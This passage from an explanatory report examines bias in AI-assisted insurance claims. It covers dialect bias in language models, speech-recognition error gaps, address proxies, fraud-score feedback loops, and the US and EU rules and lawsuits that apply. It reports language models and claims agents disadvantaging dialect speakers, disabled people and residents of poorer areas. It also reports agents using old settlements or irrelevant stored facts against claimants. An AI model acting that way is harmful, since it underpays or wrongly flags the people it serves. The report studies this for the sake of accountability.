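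The problem extends beyond one dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found bias in decisions about German dialect speakers. In all 22 significant comparisons within a model family, the larger model was more biased against texts in dialect. One likely cause is the scoring software that developers use in training to reward good answers. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that this software was about 4% less accurate on African American Language and often gave it lower scores.

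*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) provides some contrary evidence. Two small open models refused fewer requests phrased in African American or Singaporean English, and their answers were slightly closer to a reference text. But these results measure how well a model serves someone who writes in dialect, while a claims model also has to judge that person's account.

The closest experiment to a payout tested whether writing style affects which dissatisfied bank customers are awarded money. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) told models to rewrite real complaints to a US regulator in 36 styles that varied by age, education, social class and geography, while keeping every fact. Three systems then decided whether each customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. On 1,000 complaints held back for the final test, older, better-educated and higher-class styles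 did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of money awards exceeded half a percentage point. Changing relevant facts moved decisions 49 to 387 times as much as changing style.

Half a point matters because these systems rarely awarded money. Across all 3,000 complaints in the study, the largest gap between high- and low-status styles was 0.84 points, which made complaints in the low-status style about 8% less likely to be paid. If an insurer's software had the same gap, 840 of every 100,000 people who wrote in the low-status style would go unpaid because of how they wrote. Priest did not test African American English, so the effect of that dialect on a money decision could be larger.

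Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, mostly for reasons unrelated to the writer's apparent background. An examiner who compares only one pair of claims could easily mistake this instability for bias, or miss bias because of it. Asking the model to guess the writer's background doesn't help much either. GPT-4o-mini labelled 96% of the rewritten complaints as coming from young people and 92% as coming from college graduates, yet its decisions still varied with writing style.

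Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision cut GPT-4o-mini's education and class gaps by 94% and 87%, but it reversed two gaps in another system. At least one of two independent checkers also found a material change of fact in 6.5% of the rewritten texts. An insurer that tried this would need to keep the original statement as the evidence.

Names have weaker effects than dialect, sometimes in the opposite direction. Törnberg found that dialect lowered hireability ratings by about 31 points, while Black names raised them by 3 and lowered self-discipline ratings by 6. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models more than 24,000 pairs of job applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear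 preference.

In a medical test, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no difference by name or stated race that survived statistical correction, although its six cases were too few to rule out a 20-point gap in opioid decisions. One model seemed to rate minority patients' pain higher than white men's, but this was because it gave lower ratings to one name, Greg Baker, than to all the others. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) concludes that the design of an audit can affect decisions about as much as demographics do. A claims audit that changes only names could therefore clear a model that still penalises dialect, and one that uses a single name per group could find a bias that does not exist.

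Language models also make many ordinary mistakes on claims, which can hide differences in how they treat groups. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), six models made the correct decision on whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%.

### Speech recognition and voice analysis

When the man with the damaged roof phones his insurer, speech recognition may turn the call into text before any other software processes it. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

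*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on speakers from the Pacific Northwest. The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for Chicano speakers. At those rates, a 600-word statement would contain 90 errors for a white speaker and 138 for a Chicano speaker. Error rates also varied widely by vendor. Amazon's were 7% for white speakers and 13% for Chicano speakers, while IBM's were 21% and 35%.

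Most transcription errors are harmless, but a lost syllable can turn "I wasn't on my phone" into an admission of fault. Errors can also make two accounts of the same accident look inconsistent, which a fraud model may treat as a warning sign. The transcript still contains the speaker's grammar, so dialect can also affect a language model's output.

Earlier research had found similar gaps, which *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) attributes mainly to training recordings that come disproportionately from white speakers of standard American English. When *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) forgave substitutions between similar sounds, error rates fell but the pattern across groups remained. This is indirect evidence against a defense a vendor might offer, that the software mishears accents but still captures the meaning.

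Disability raises speech recognition error rates too. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reviews studies that found lower accuracy for people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome and dysarthria, a condition that slurs speech. In one study, error rates ranged from 15% to 34% for older adults without cognitive problems and from 23% to 34% for those with memory complaints, mild impairment or dementia, with the size of the gap depending on the speaking task.

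Voice analysis is meant to draw conclusions from how a person sounds. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), which describes a prototype for reading claims files, lists tone of conversation and behaviour that indicates fraud as subjects for future research. Such analysis could harm disabled claimants. Software that treats long pauses as evasive would penalise people who stammer, and software that flags a lack of distress after a fire could misjudge someone whose Parkinson's disease has flattened his voice.

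### When an address follows a real cost

An insurer cannot simply delete the address, because some costs depend on it. The uses differ in how well they track what the claimant has lost:

| Use of the address | Does it follow a real cost? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labour rate | Yes, if it comes from local shops' prices | The insurer takes the rate from its own past payments |
| Prices of comparable cars | Yes, within the area where the owner could reasonably shop | A narrow search finds only a few cheap cars |
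| Storm records | They are evidence that the damage could have happened | The map is too coarse to place one house |
| Fraud score | No | Records reflect where investigators looked |
| Average past payment | No | Old underpayments lower new estimates |

Even a legitimate use of a driver's address involves choices, such as how far from her home to search for similar cars. Suppose similar cars average $8,400 within 10 miles and $9,000 within 50 miles. If her car is a total loss, the narrower search costs her $600. The search distance can also determine whether the car is a total loss. Under the 75% rule described earlier, a $6,500 repair goes ahead if the car is valued at $9,000, but not if it is valued at $8,400, where the limit is $6,300.

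Consumer Federation of America (2026) compared home insurance quotes for otherwise identical homes and owners in different ZIP codes. Real Estate News (2026) reports that people in majority-Black ZIP codes paid 16% more on average, or about $500 a year. The gap remained after the group controlled for environmental risk, the age and density of housing, and the frequency and cost of claims. The group acknowledges in an appendix that its method does not prove that racial make-up causes higher premiums. The comparison also covers premiums rather than claim payments, and an insurer could charge a neighbourhood more while paying its claims fairly.

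### Learning from past payments

There is less evidence about payouts themselves. Browne, Hofmann and Lin (2020), in *Race Discrimination in the Adjudication of Claims*, studied 846 earthquake claims in Oklahoma from 2010 to 2016. Insurers paid 8 of 52 claims (15%) in the ten ZIP codes with the highest Black share of the population, and 23 of 43 (53%) in the ten with the lowest.

Those raw numbers are small and the areas differed in other ways, so the researchers also controlled for the earthquake and the distance from its centre. They estimated that a claim from the ZIP code with the highest Black share was about 19 percentage points less likely to be paid than one from an area with almost no Black residents. Adding controls for income, home values and policy terms strengthened the link between Black share and non-payment. Paid claims were also smaller in areas with more Black residents.

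Browne and colleagues could not determine the cause. Areas with more Black residents had somewhat more claims from places where official maps showed no likely damage, which may have made adjusters suspicious of every claim from those areas. The researchers could not rule out prejudice either, and they caution that their results do not generalise. Whatever the reason for the decisions, software trained on them would be given them as correct answers.

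In a hypothetical example, an insurer has 10,000 past claims, half from poorer areas, and each car cost $2,000 to repair. Adjusters paid the full $2,000 in better-off areas and 5% less, $1,900, in poorer ones. The insurer trains a model to predict past payments from photos. Since the damage is the same everywhere, only clues to the area can help the model predict a payment.

If a photo's background correctly indicates the kind of area 80% of the time, then 80% of photos with a poor-looking background come from poorer areas, where past payments averaged $1,900. The other 20% come from better-off areas, where they averaged $2,000. The average past payment for photos with a poor-looking background is therefore 0.8 × 1,900 + 0.2 × 2,000 = $1,920. For the other photos, it is $1,980. The model predicts these averages, so claimants from poorer areas receive 0.8 × 1,920 + 0.2 × 1,980 = $1,932 on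 average, and those from better-off areas receive $1,968.

The insurer then crops out the background, and the gap disappears. Later it adds the ZIP code to improve accuracy. If the ZIP code identifies the kind of area 90% of the time, the same arithmetic gives a larger gap than the photo did:

| Who or what sets the payment | Poorer areas | Better-off areas | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past adjusters | $1,900 | $2,000 | $100 |
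| Model using damage and background | $1,932 | $1,968 | $36 |
| Model using damage only | $1,950 | $1,950 | $0 |
| Model using damage and ZIP code | $1,918 | $1,982 | $64 |

The model that uses only the damage treats both groups alike but underpays everyone by $50, because it was trained on payments that were too low on average. It would pass a test for gaps between groups. Comparing its valuations with actual repair costs would reveal the shortfall, unless mechanics had skipped work to fit what the insurer would pay, which would make the invoices too low as well.

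The ZIP code also brings the model's predictions closer to past payments, and developers do aim to match past practice. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) trained a model on historical warranty claims and reports as a success that the model's recommendations closely match how staff had handled claims, which is a reasonable test if the staff were right.

### How fraud scores learn from investigations

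Insurers confirm fraud only in claims they investigate. In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods with the same fraud rate, investigators found 20 frauds in the 1,000 claims they checked in the first and 10 in the 500 they checked in the second. The effect of these records depends on how the insurer uses them.

If it divides the next year's 1,500 investigations in proportion to recorded fraud, it again checks 1,000 and 500 claims and finds 20 and 10 frauds. The original imbalance continues indefinitely, and each year's results appear to justify it.

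If the insurer instead investigates only the claims with the highest scores, and the scores depend mainly on neighbourhood, all 1,500 checks go to the first neighbourhood. Investigators find 30 frauds there and none in the second. The two-year totals are 50 and 10, and after a third year they are 80 and 10. The insurer has now recorded eight times as much fraud in the first neighbourhood, although the two are equally honest, and it investigates 1,470 honest people there each year.

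*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) notes that insurers commonly always select the top-scoring claims, and proposes adding some randomness so that investigators still check high-scoring claims most often but occasionally check low-scoring ones. If the insurer in the example set aside 500 of its checks and divided them equally between the two neighbourhoods, it would expect to find about five frauds in each. With numbers that small, it might find three in one and eight in the other in a single year, so the comparison would need several years or more checks.

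Dividing the number of frauds found by the number of investigations, instead of the number of claims, also helps. In the example, this gives 2% in both neighbourhoods whenever investigators check any claims there, but only because they choose claims at random within each neighbourhood. If they checked all kinds of claims in the first neighbourhood but only the most suspicious ones in the second, the second would show a higher rate.

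The loop is worse when the insurer treats suspicion as proof. A claimant who faces repeated demands for documents may give up, and the insurer may record the abandoned claim as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated a fraud model that learned from its own false alarms in this way. The gap between groups' false alarm rates tended to widen over time, even when the researchers had first set separate thresholds to equalize them.

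### Agents that read the whole file

A conventional model receives a fixed list of inputs, but a language-model agent may choose which records to open. Given access to the whole customer file, it could read old emails, call transcripts, previous addresses and earlier settlements before suggesting a payment for a damaged bumper.

Each additional record can make a guess about the claimant more accurate. In the example above, guesses based on the photo background were right 80% of the time, and guesses based on the ZIP code were right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and both point to a poorer area, the probability that the claimant lives in one is (0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 97%. Real cues overlap, so the gain would usually be smaller, but a full file contains many more than two cues.

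The file also contains the claimant's history with the insurer. If she accepted $1,400 for $1,700 of damage three years ago, an agent could treat the lower figure as a guide to what she will accept now. Old transcription errors and fraud flags would remain in the file, and an agent could still treat an unconfirmed flag as a reason for caution.

An insurer could instruct the agent to disregard anything unrelated to the loss, but current models are poor at this. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tested whether assistants could ignore stored preferences that had no bearing on a request. In one version of the test, people did so 86% of the time and language models 6% to 38% of the time. For instance, when a user wanted a gift for a cat, a stored preference for lively reunions pushed the suggestions towards a party. The test concerned tastes, and models may find irrelevant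 facts about a claimant easier or harder to ignore.

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) warns that stored personal details can turn a single biased response into a tendency that recurs across tasks. A claimant who mentioned depression in a call about a burst pipe could then face the same bias in a car claim years later. Limiting the agent to records about the current loss would prevent much of this, but it would also keep the agent from seeing that a claimant had already been paid for the same dent.

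## Which laws a biased valuation could break

An insurer that pays a driver less because of her dialect or the street she lives on may break laws that states wrote long before insurers used AI. State insurance departments enforce most of these laws. Federal housing law also applies to some home claims, and a few states have added rules on AI or outside data. The newer rules differ in whether they apply to claims, which information they cover and whether insurers must look for bias.

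### Unfair practices laws

States base much of their insurance law on two NAIC model acts. The Unfair Trade Practices Act bans unfair discrimination, but mostly in the sale of insurance. For life and health policies, the ban extends to the benefits an insurer pays. For property and casualty policies, it mainly stops insurers from refusing, cancelling or limiting cover because of traits such as race or sex, or solely because of a property's location. This wording doesn't clearly cover a low estimate for a dented bumper, because the driver already has the cover she bought, though a regulator could argue that underpaying her claim limits that cover.

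The Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act fits biased valuations better. It requires insurers to try in good faith to reach a prompt and fair settlement once their liability is reasonably clear, to investigate before refusing to pay, and to explain a denial or compromise offer accurately. An examiner doesn't have to prove anything about race. If a dent costs $1,000 to fix and the insurer pays $880 because the background of a photo lowered its software's estimate, the insurer has underpaid, regardless of who owns the car.

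One underpayment is usually not enough, however, because under the model act an insurer commits an unfair practice only if it consciously disregards the rules or breaks them often enough to indicate a general business practice. Software can make frequency easier to prove because it repeats its errors. If an insurer handles 40,000 car claims a year, a flaw that affects 5% of them underpays 2,000 people. But an examiner who reads files one at a time could miss the pattern. Body shops quote different prices for the same dent, so $880 and $1,000 can each look reasonable. The examiner would have to compare many claims to see that the lower figure goes mostly to drivers from poorer neighborhoods.

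The model act gives claimants no right to sue, so state insurance departments have to enforce it. Some states let claimants sue under other laws. In Colorado, for example, policyholders whose insurer unreasonably delays or denies payment can recover twice the covered benefit plus legal fees.

### What the model bulletin adds

The NAIC adopted its model bulletin on insurers' use of AI on December 4, 2023. The law firm Day Pitney's *NAIC Adopts Revised Model Bulletin on AI* (2023) explains that unfair trade practices and claims settlement laws still bind an insurer that uses AI, including a vendor's AI. Connecticut adopted a version in February 2024. According to Day Pitney (2024), the state was telling insurers how it would use its existing powers, without passing a new law.

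Departments that adopt the bulletin expect four things of insurers:

- a written program for the responsible use of AI, with named responsibilities, monitoring, audits and training, that covers claim payments and fraud detection as well as pricing
- testing for errors, bias and possible unfair discrimination, which the bulletin encourages without setting a metric, a sample size or a pass mark
- checks on vendors before and after the insurer buys their systems, and contracts that let the insurer audit them and require them to cooperate with regulators
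- documents on request, including the program itself, test records and vendor contracts

A department can ask for these documents during a market conduct examination, its formal review of how an insurer treats customers. The supplement gives examiners standard questions for these requests.

None of this creates a new prohibition. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* says the bulletin "carries no authority". An insurer does not break a law merely by lacking a written program, although an examiner may reasonably look harder at its claims.

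The bulletin applies to AI systems whatever kind of data they use. The NAIC's definition of an AI system, quoted by Cole and colleagues, includes any machine-based system that generates outputs influencing decisions. The bulletin therefore covers a model that estimates damage from a claimant's own photo, even if an adjuster makes the final decision.

Its weakest point is that it doesn't define "bias". According to Day Pitney, industry and consumer representatives both complained that the term had no connection to existing statutes. The NAIC committee considered replacing it with "unfair discrimination" or "statistical bias", but kept "bias" because it decided that neither phrase captured what the committee meant.

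The result of a bias test can depend on how bias is defined. Suppose a model overestimates repair costs by an average of $60 for white claimants and underestimates them by an average of $60 for Black claimants, and each group files half the claims. The model's average error is zero, so a statistician checking only for overall bias would find none, while an examiner comparing the groups would find a $120 gap.

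By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to NAIC (2026). Hawaii was the only state to join after March 2025. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own insurance rules or guidance instead. The other 22 states, including Florida, Georgia and Ohio, are in neither group, but their unfair practices laws still apply to insurers that use AI.

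Connecticut goes further than the model by requiring insurers based in the state to complete an AI certification every year (Connecticut Insurance Department, 2024). Examiners can hold each company to what it states in this certification, which replaced an earlier one about data.

### Colorado's ban on unfair discrimination

Colorado has the most detailed state statute. Its legislature passed *Senate Bill 21-169* in June 2021, and the law took effect that September. It bars insurers from unfairly discriminating in any insurance practice based on race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. It also bars them from using external consumer data, or algorithms and models that rely on such data, in a way that unfairly discriminates on those grounds.

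The general ban applies directly, but the ban on discriminatory use of external data operates "pursuant to rules adopted by the commissioner", who must write them separately for each type of insurance. Both bans cover claims, because the statute defines insurance practices to include claims management along with marketing, underwriting and pricing.

The definition of unfair discrimination has four elements. The example in the right-hand column is hypothetical and concerns a tool that values totaled cars:

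| Element | What an examiner might find |
|---|---|
| The insurer uses external consumer data, or an algorithm or model that uses them | The tool adjusts car values with neighbourhood data from a vendor |
| The data or model correlates with a protected trait | The neighbourhood data predict race |
| The use results in a disproportionately negative outcome for the group | Black owners receive $400 less on average for equivalent cars |
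| The negative outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice" | Local car prices explain $150 of the gap, and nothing explains the other $250 |

The definition doesn't require intent, so an insurer can break the law without knowing what its model has learned. Unlike the disparate impact test that courts use, it also doesn't require the state to identify a less harmful practice that would serve the insurer equally well.

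The fourth element is the hardest to apply to claims. Legislators wrote that the underlying practice includes "losses and costs for underwriting". That suits pricing, where an insurer can show that a group costs more to cover. For a repair estimate, the natural comparison is the cost of the claimant's own repair. An insurer might argue that claims management also includes controlling fraud, and that some neighbourhoods produce more of it. The statute does not specify how large a difference in valuations that would excuse, and the insurer's fraud records may only reflect where it sent investigators.

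The definition begins with the word "include", so the general ban could cover discrimination that involves no external data. It would then apply to a model that uses only claimants' photos and underpays people with dark skin. The narrower reading is that legislators meant to regulate only the use of external data, the subject of the bill's findings.

The statute does not prohibit "longstanding and well-established common industry practices in settling claims", or require insurers to test them, unless they form part of the testing of a model that also uses external data. An insurer can therefore keep depreciating roofs by age without testing the method. But if it adds the depreciation figure to a model that also uses purchased neighbourhood data, it has to test the two together.

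The statute's definition of an algorithm covers a computational process that "informs" human decisions, so an insurer can't avoid the statute by classifying its photo software as support. That classification matters more under the NAIC's draft supplement.

Insurers do not have to ask customers for their race or any other protected trait. The commissioner can examine the algorithms an insurer uses in any practice, but must give the insurer a reasonable time to fix a discriminatory model. Test results and other documents that insurers hand over are confidential. Claimants cannot obtain them by subpoena or use them as evidence in a private suit, though the commissioner can use them in enforcement and may publish aggregated data. Confidentiality gives insurers less reason to fear testing, but a driver may never learn that their insurer found a disparity.

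### Regulation 10-1-1

The commissioner's rules first covered life insurance, in November 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1*, in force since October 15, 2025, extended them to private passenger auto insurance and health benefit plans. Insurers in these lines that use external consumer data in any practice, including claims, must set up a system to determine whether that use may discriminate unfairly.

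The board or one of its committees must oversee the system. The insurer must keep an up-to-date inventory of its external data and the models that use them, with version control, and must record how each model performs over time. When the insurer makes an adverse decision using such data, it must give the customer enough information "to take meaningful action". This duty may matter more than board oversight to a driver who receives a low repair estimate. An insurer that buys a model from a vendor remains responsible for all these duties.

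Auto insurers had to send the division a progress report by December 1, 2025, and a compliance report by July 1, 2026, and must now report every year. The compliance report is at most ten pages long, and an officer signs it. An officer who cannot attest to compliance must submit a corrective plan instead. Insurers that use no external data file a yearly statement saying so.

The statute protects people on nine grounds, but the regulation requires insurers to look only for unfair discrimination by race. An auto insurer could comply with the regulation without checking whether its phone system misunderstands people who stammer, though it would still have to obey the statute's general ban.

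The regulation also gives little attention to claims. Insurers must form a governance group from their key departments, and the regulation lists legal, compliance, risk management, product development, underwriting, actuarial, data science, marketing and customer service, but not claims. The list applies "as applicable", so an insurer can include its claims managers. If it simply copies the list, the group may have no one who knows how adjusters use the software.

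Insurers must also document quantitative tests that follow the division's requirements. The division has drafted numerical thresholds for these tests, but a ten-page governance report does not show whether anyone has compared payouts by race.

### Whether a claimant's photo is external data

Regulation 10-1-1 defines external consumer data for auto insurers as information used to "supplement or supplant" traditional factors or practices, or to establish lifestyle indicators. Its examples include locations, social media habits, biometric data and data from internet-connected devices, but the regulation does not mention photographs.

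A photo that a driver takes of her own bumper probably falls outside this definition, because adjusters have looked at damage photos for decades and she supplies the picture herself as part of her claim. The reference to internet-connected devices doesn't cover the photo either. The regulation excludes devices that "require direct human intervention" to collect and exchange data, and she has to point her phone and press a button. That exclusion would not apply to a dashboard camera that uploads footage by itself.

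The opposing argument is that software can draw information from a photo that no adjuster would traditionally have used. The answer may then depend on what the insurer extracts:

| What the insurer uses | Is it external consumer data in an auto claim? |
|---|---|
| The bumper photo, only to find damage | Probably not |
| A facial template, to find repeat claimants | Yes, as biometric data |
| Map coordinates stored in the photo file | Probably, as a location |
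| A wealth score inferred from the driveway | Probably, as a lifestyle indicator |
| A street image bought from a vendor | Probably, as supplementary outside information |
| The words of a recorded call | Probably not |
| A voiceprint made from the call | Yes, as biometric data |

These answers are interpretations of the text, and an insurer could dispute most of them. They also leave out the most common risk, which is that a neural network may use the driveway in a damage photo as a sign of wealth without producing an identifiable wealth score. Its owner could then truthfully say that the only input was a photo of the damage.

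An examiner can sometimes avoid the question of whether a photo counts as external data. If the same model also uses an outside roof score, a purchased income estimate or other clearly external data, the regulation covers the whole model, including the photo as one of its inputs. Asking for a list of every input is therefore more useful than arguing about the photo alone.

Homeowners claims have less protection because Regulation 10-1-1 does not apply to homeowners insurance. A Colorado insurer can use purchased data to value the man's hail-damaged roof without setting up the system or filing the yearly report that the regulation requires. The commissioner can still investigate, and the statute's general ban still covers his claim, because legislators exempted title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial policies but not home insurance.

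The better reading of the statute is that it already protects homeowners from unfairly discriminatory valuations, although the state lacks the reports that would help it find them. The general ban prohibits unfair discrimination, which the statute defines by reference to external data. An insurer could still argue that legislators meant to control external data only through rules, so nothing restricts its use in home claims until the commissioner writes some.

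### Other states and Europe

California's Bulletin 2022-5, from June 2022, expressly covers allegations of racial bias in claims practices, as well as in marketing, rating and underwriting. One of its examples is insurers sending claims from inner-city ZIP codes to their fraud investigators. It reminds insurers of existing law and does not set a numerical test. California may soon add to this guidance. The insurance department is surveying insurers about their AI systems, with answers due on December 30, 2026. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that the department will use the results to decide whether it needs more safeguards, transparency standards or guidance. A public workshop on December 15 will also cover insurers' responsibility for vendors' technology.

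New York's Circular Letter No. 7, from July 2024, is more demanding about statistics but covers only underwriting and pricing, so it does not instruct insurers to test their repair estimates for racial gaps. State unfair practices law still governs how New York insurers pay claims.

Texas's 2026 bulletin B-0003-26 does cover claims handling. According to a summary in ResourcePro's *Texas TDI Issues New AI Bulletin*, insurers and their vendors must ensure that AI-supported decisions comply with existing law. The Texas Department of Insurance expects testing, verification and human review of consequential decisions. It will check compliance through examinations, product filings and consumer complaints, and insurers must be ready to produce documents about specific uses of AI.

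Connecticut may go further. In December 2026 the state proposed ongoing testing of insurers' AI, according to *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026). Insurers would also need a way to halt unauthorised AI actions, which would matter for agents that open files or send offers on their own. Testing would help claimants more if it continued after an insurer's vendor updated its model, since an update can change which groups a model favours. Until the state adopts the proposal, insurers there remain under the 2024 bulletin.

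The European Union's AI Act classifies AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The high-risk list does not cover home and car claims, but it does cover software that infers emotions or intentions from a face or voice. A European insurer that used voice analysis to look for dishonest claimants would therefore face those duties. For AI outside the list, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national supervisors, issued an opinion in August 2025. It explains how existing insurance law applies, including to claims, and asks for fair data, records and human oversight in proportion to the risk.

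| Rule | Does it reach claims? | Does it reach photos? | Does it require numerical testing? | Who sees the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model bulletin | Yes | Yes, if AI processes them | No, it encourages testing | State department, on request |
| Colorado SB21-169 | Yes | Disputed | Leaves tests to rules | Commissioner, in confidence |
| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 | Auto yes, home no | Only some data drawn from them | Yes, for race, to the division's requirements | Division, in confidence |
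| California Bulletin 2022-5 | Yes | Yes, as part of claims handling | No | No routine report |
| New York Circular Letter No. 7 | No | No | Not for claims | Not applicable to claims |
| Texas B-0003-26 | Yes | Yes, if AI processes them | Testing, with no stated metric | State department, on request |
| Connecticut bulletin | Yes | Yes, if AI processes them | No; the 2026 proposal would add ongoing testing | State department, on request |
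| EU AI Act | Rarely, for home and car | Mainly for emotion or biometric analysis | Not for ordinary home and car claims | Not applicable to most such claims |
| EIOPA opinion | Yes | Yes, if AI processes them | No set metric | National supervisors |

The most demanding rules tend to be the narrowest. Colorado requires numerical results, but its coverage depends on where the data came from, so photos may not be covered. The model bulletin and the Texas bulletin clearly cover photos, but an insurer can satisfy them with a test it designs itself.

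### The Fair Housing Act and *Huskey v. State Farm*

The main federal challenge to automated claims handling relies on the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Matteson, Illinois, sued in December 2022 on behalf of Black State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states. Her complaint in *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (2022) alleges that hail damaged her roof on June 12, 2021, and that she heard nothing from the company for more than a month. She alleges that an adjuster who came in August priced the indoor damage but declined to inspect the outside of the roof.

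Nearly four months after she filed her first claim with State Farm, the company agreed to pay only for the internal repairs. Water from the unrepaired roof then damaged her kitchen and two bathrooms. She estimated that she had 20 to 30 conversations with the company.

The plaintiffs blame software that separates simple claims from those that need scrutiny. They allege that it relies on proxies for race, including physical appearance, voice, location and browsing history, and on past claims data that reflect racial bias. Photos and calls can reveal a claimant's race in similar ways. But the lawyers made these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that they believed them without direct proof.

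Their statistical evidence came from the polling company YouGov, which surveyed 648 white and 151 Black State Farm policyholders in 2021:

| What policyholders reported | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment within a month | 39% | 30% | 9 points |
| A request for extra material | 46% | 64% | 18 points |
| Three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% | 9 points |

The gap in requests for extra material is the most convincing. If everyone in the sample answered, its 95% confidence interval is about 9 to 27 points. The interval for the gap in prompt payment is about 1 to 17 points, so we can't tell from the survey alone whether that gap is large or trivial.

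Even the best-supported gap has other possible explanations. The complaint's comparison does not adjust for the kind of loss, the size of the claim or the age of the house, and insurers may ask more questions about older roofs regardless of who owns them. Respondents also answered from memory. The survey had no access to the software, so its results cannot separate the effect of an algorithm from that of adjusters. It also did not measure underpayment. The complaint's allegation that Black policyholders had to do more work "just to get the same pay out" concerns delay and effort.

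State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case, but on September 11, 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall let part of it continue. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, she dismissed a claim that State Farm had made housing unavailable, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that they lost their homes. She dismissed another because the section of the act on housing finance does not cover insurers. She let a third claim, about discrimination in the terms and services connected with housing, continue because she considered home insurance closely enough related to housing sales.

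She also found that the plaintiffs "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the racial disparities, as Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) reported. This is a low standard, because a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The ruling means that the theory can support a lawsuit, not that State Farm discriminated.

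The court also rejected State Farm's argument under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a 1945 law that stops general federal statutes from overriding state insurance regulation. The court left open whether the argument could succeed later, depending on how the case develops.

The case has moved slowly since then. In February 2024 a magistrate judge limited the first stage of discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence, to the algorithmic tools that State Farm uses to sort claims. He observed that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He postponed discovery of claims data for the whole class. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused the plaintiffs' request to compel more evidence. Discovery was still going on in February 2026, more than three years after Huskey sued, and the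 case remained open in June.

An insurance examiner starts from an easier position because she can use her department's existing powers to ask for a list of tools and a file of claims outcomes, without first persuading a judge that a disparity exists.

The Fair Housing Act would not help the driver with the crushed bumper, because her claim does not involve housing. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 bans racial discrimination in contracts, including insurance contracts, but a plaintiff must prove intent. So for car claims, state law has to deal with proxies that nobody chose deliberately.

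### Class actions over totaled cars

Car owners have brought many class actions over the software that values totaled cars. They typically allege that it lowers every payment by reducing the advertised prices of comparable cars, on the assumption that buyers negotiate. A shared formula may suit a class action because one ruling on it could settle thousands of small disputes.

Courts have hesitated to allow class actions because a flawed formula does not necessarily underpay every owner. Suppose an insurer's software takes 5% off the prices of comparable cars and pays two owners $8,550 each. An owner whose car was worth $9,000 lost $450, while one whose car had worn tyres and was worth $8,500 gained $50. Finding out which owners lost money may require evidence about every car. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to allow a class action over totaled cars in 2022 for roughly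 this reason. In April 2026, the full Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, also limited class actions in a decision on totaled-car valuation.

These cases concerned the accuracy of payments, not race, but a class action over discrimination would face the same difficulty. A group of Black drivers could show that an insurer paid them $250 less on average for equivalent cars and still struggle to show that each member lost money. Few people will hire a lawyer over $250. If class actions are unavailable, the practical remedy is a state examination, because a regulator can order changes to a model without proving the value of every car.

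An owner can still challenge her own valuation, and a class may succeed if the insurer did not follow a valuation method required by the policy or state law. The breach is then the same for every class member, although the amount owed may differ.

### Federal policy

The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that plaintiffs can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act if they identify a policy that causes the disparity. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement the lowest practical priority, and in January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing its disparate impact regulations.

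Neither step ends private suits such as Huskey's, because her right to sue comes from the statute and the Supreme Court's reading of it. The main change is that a homeowner who complains to a federal agency about an algorithm's effect, without evidence of intent, now has less reason to expect an investigation. The order also doesn't affect state insurance departments, which enforce their own laws.

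The administration has also tried to limit state AI rules. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later, Levy (2026) reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning, while Congress had stalled.

Only an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit can displace a state statute; an executive order cannot. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal law does not override a state law regulating insurance unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance. A federal AI statute that never mentioned insurance could therefore displace state rules for other industries but leave Colorado's law in force. Congress could remove this protection by naming insurance in the bill.

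State Farm has used the same act to argue that federal housing law should not apply to its claims handling. But the act may also keep insurers that want a single national AI rule under fifty state regulators.

### Whether existing law is enough

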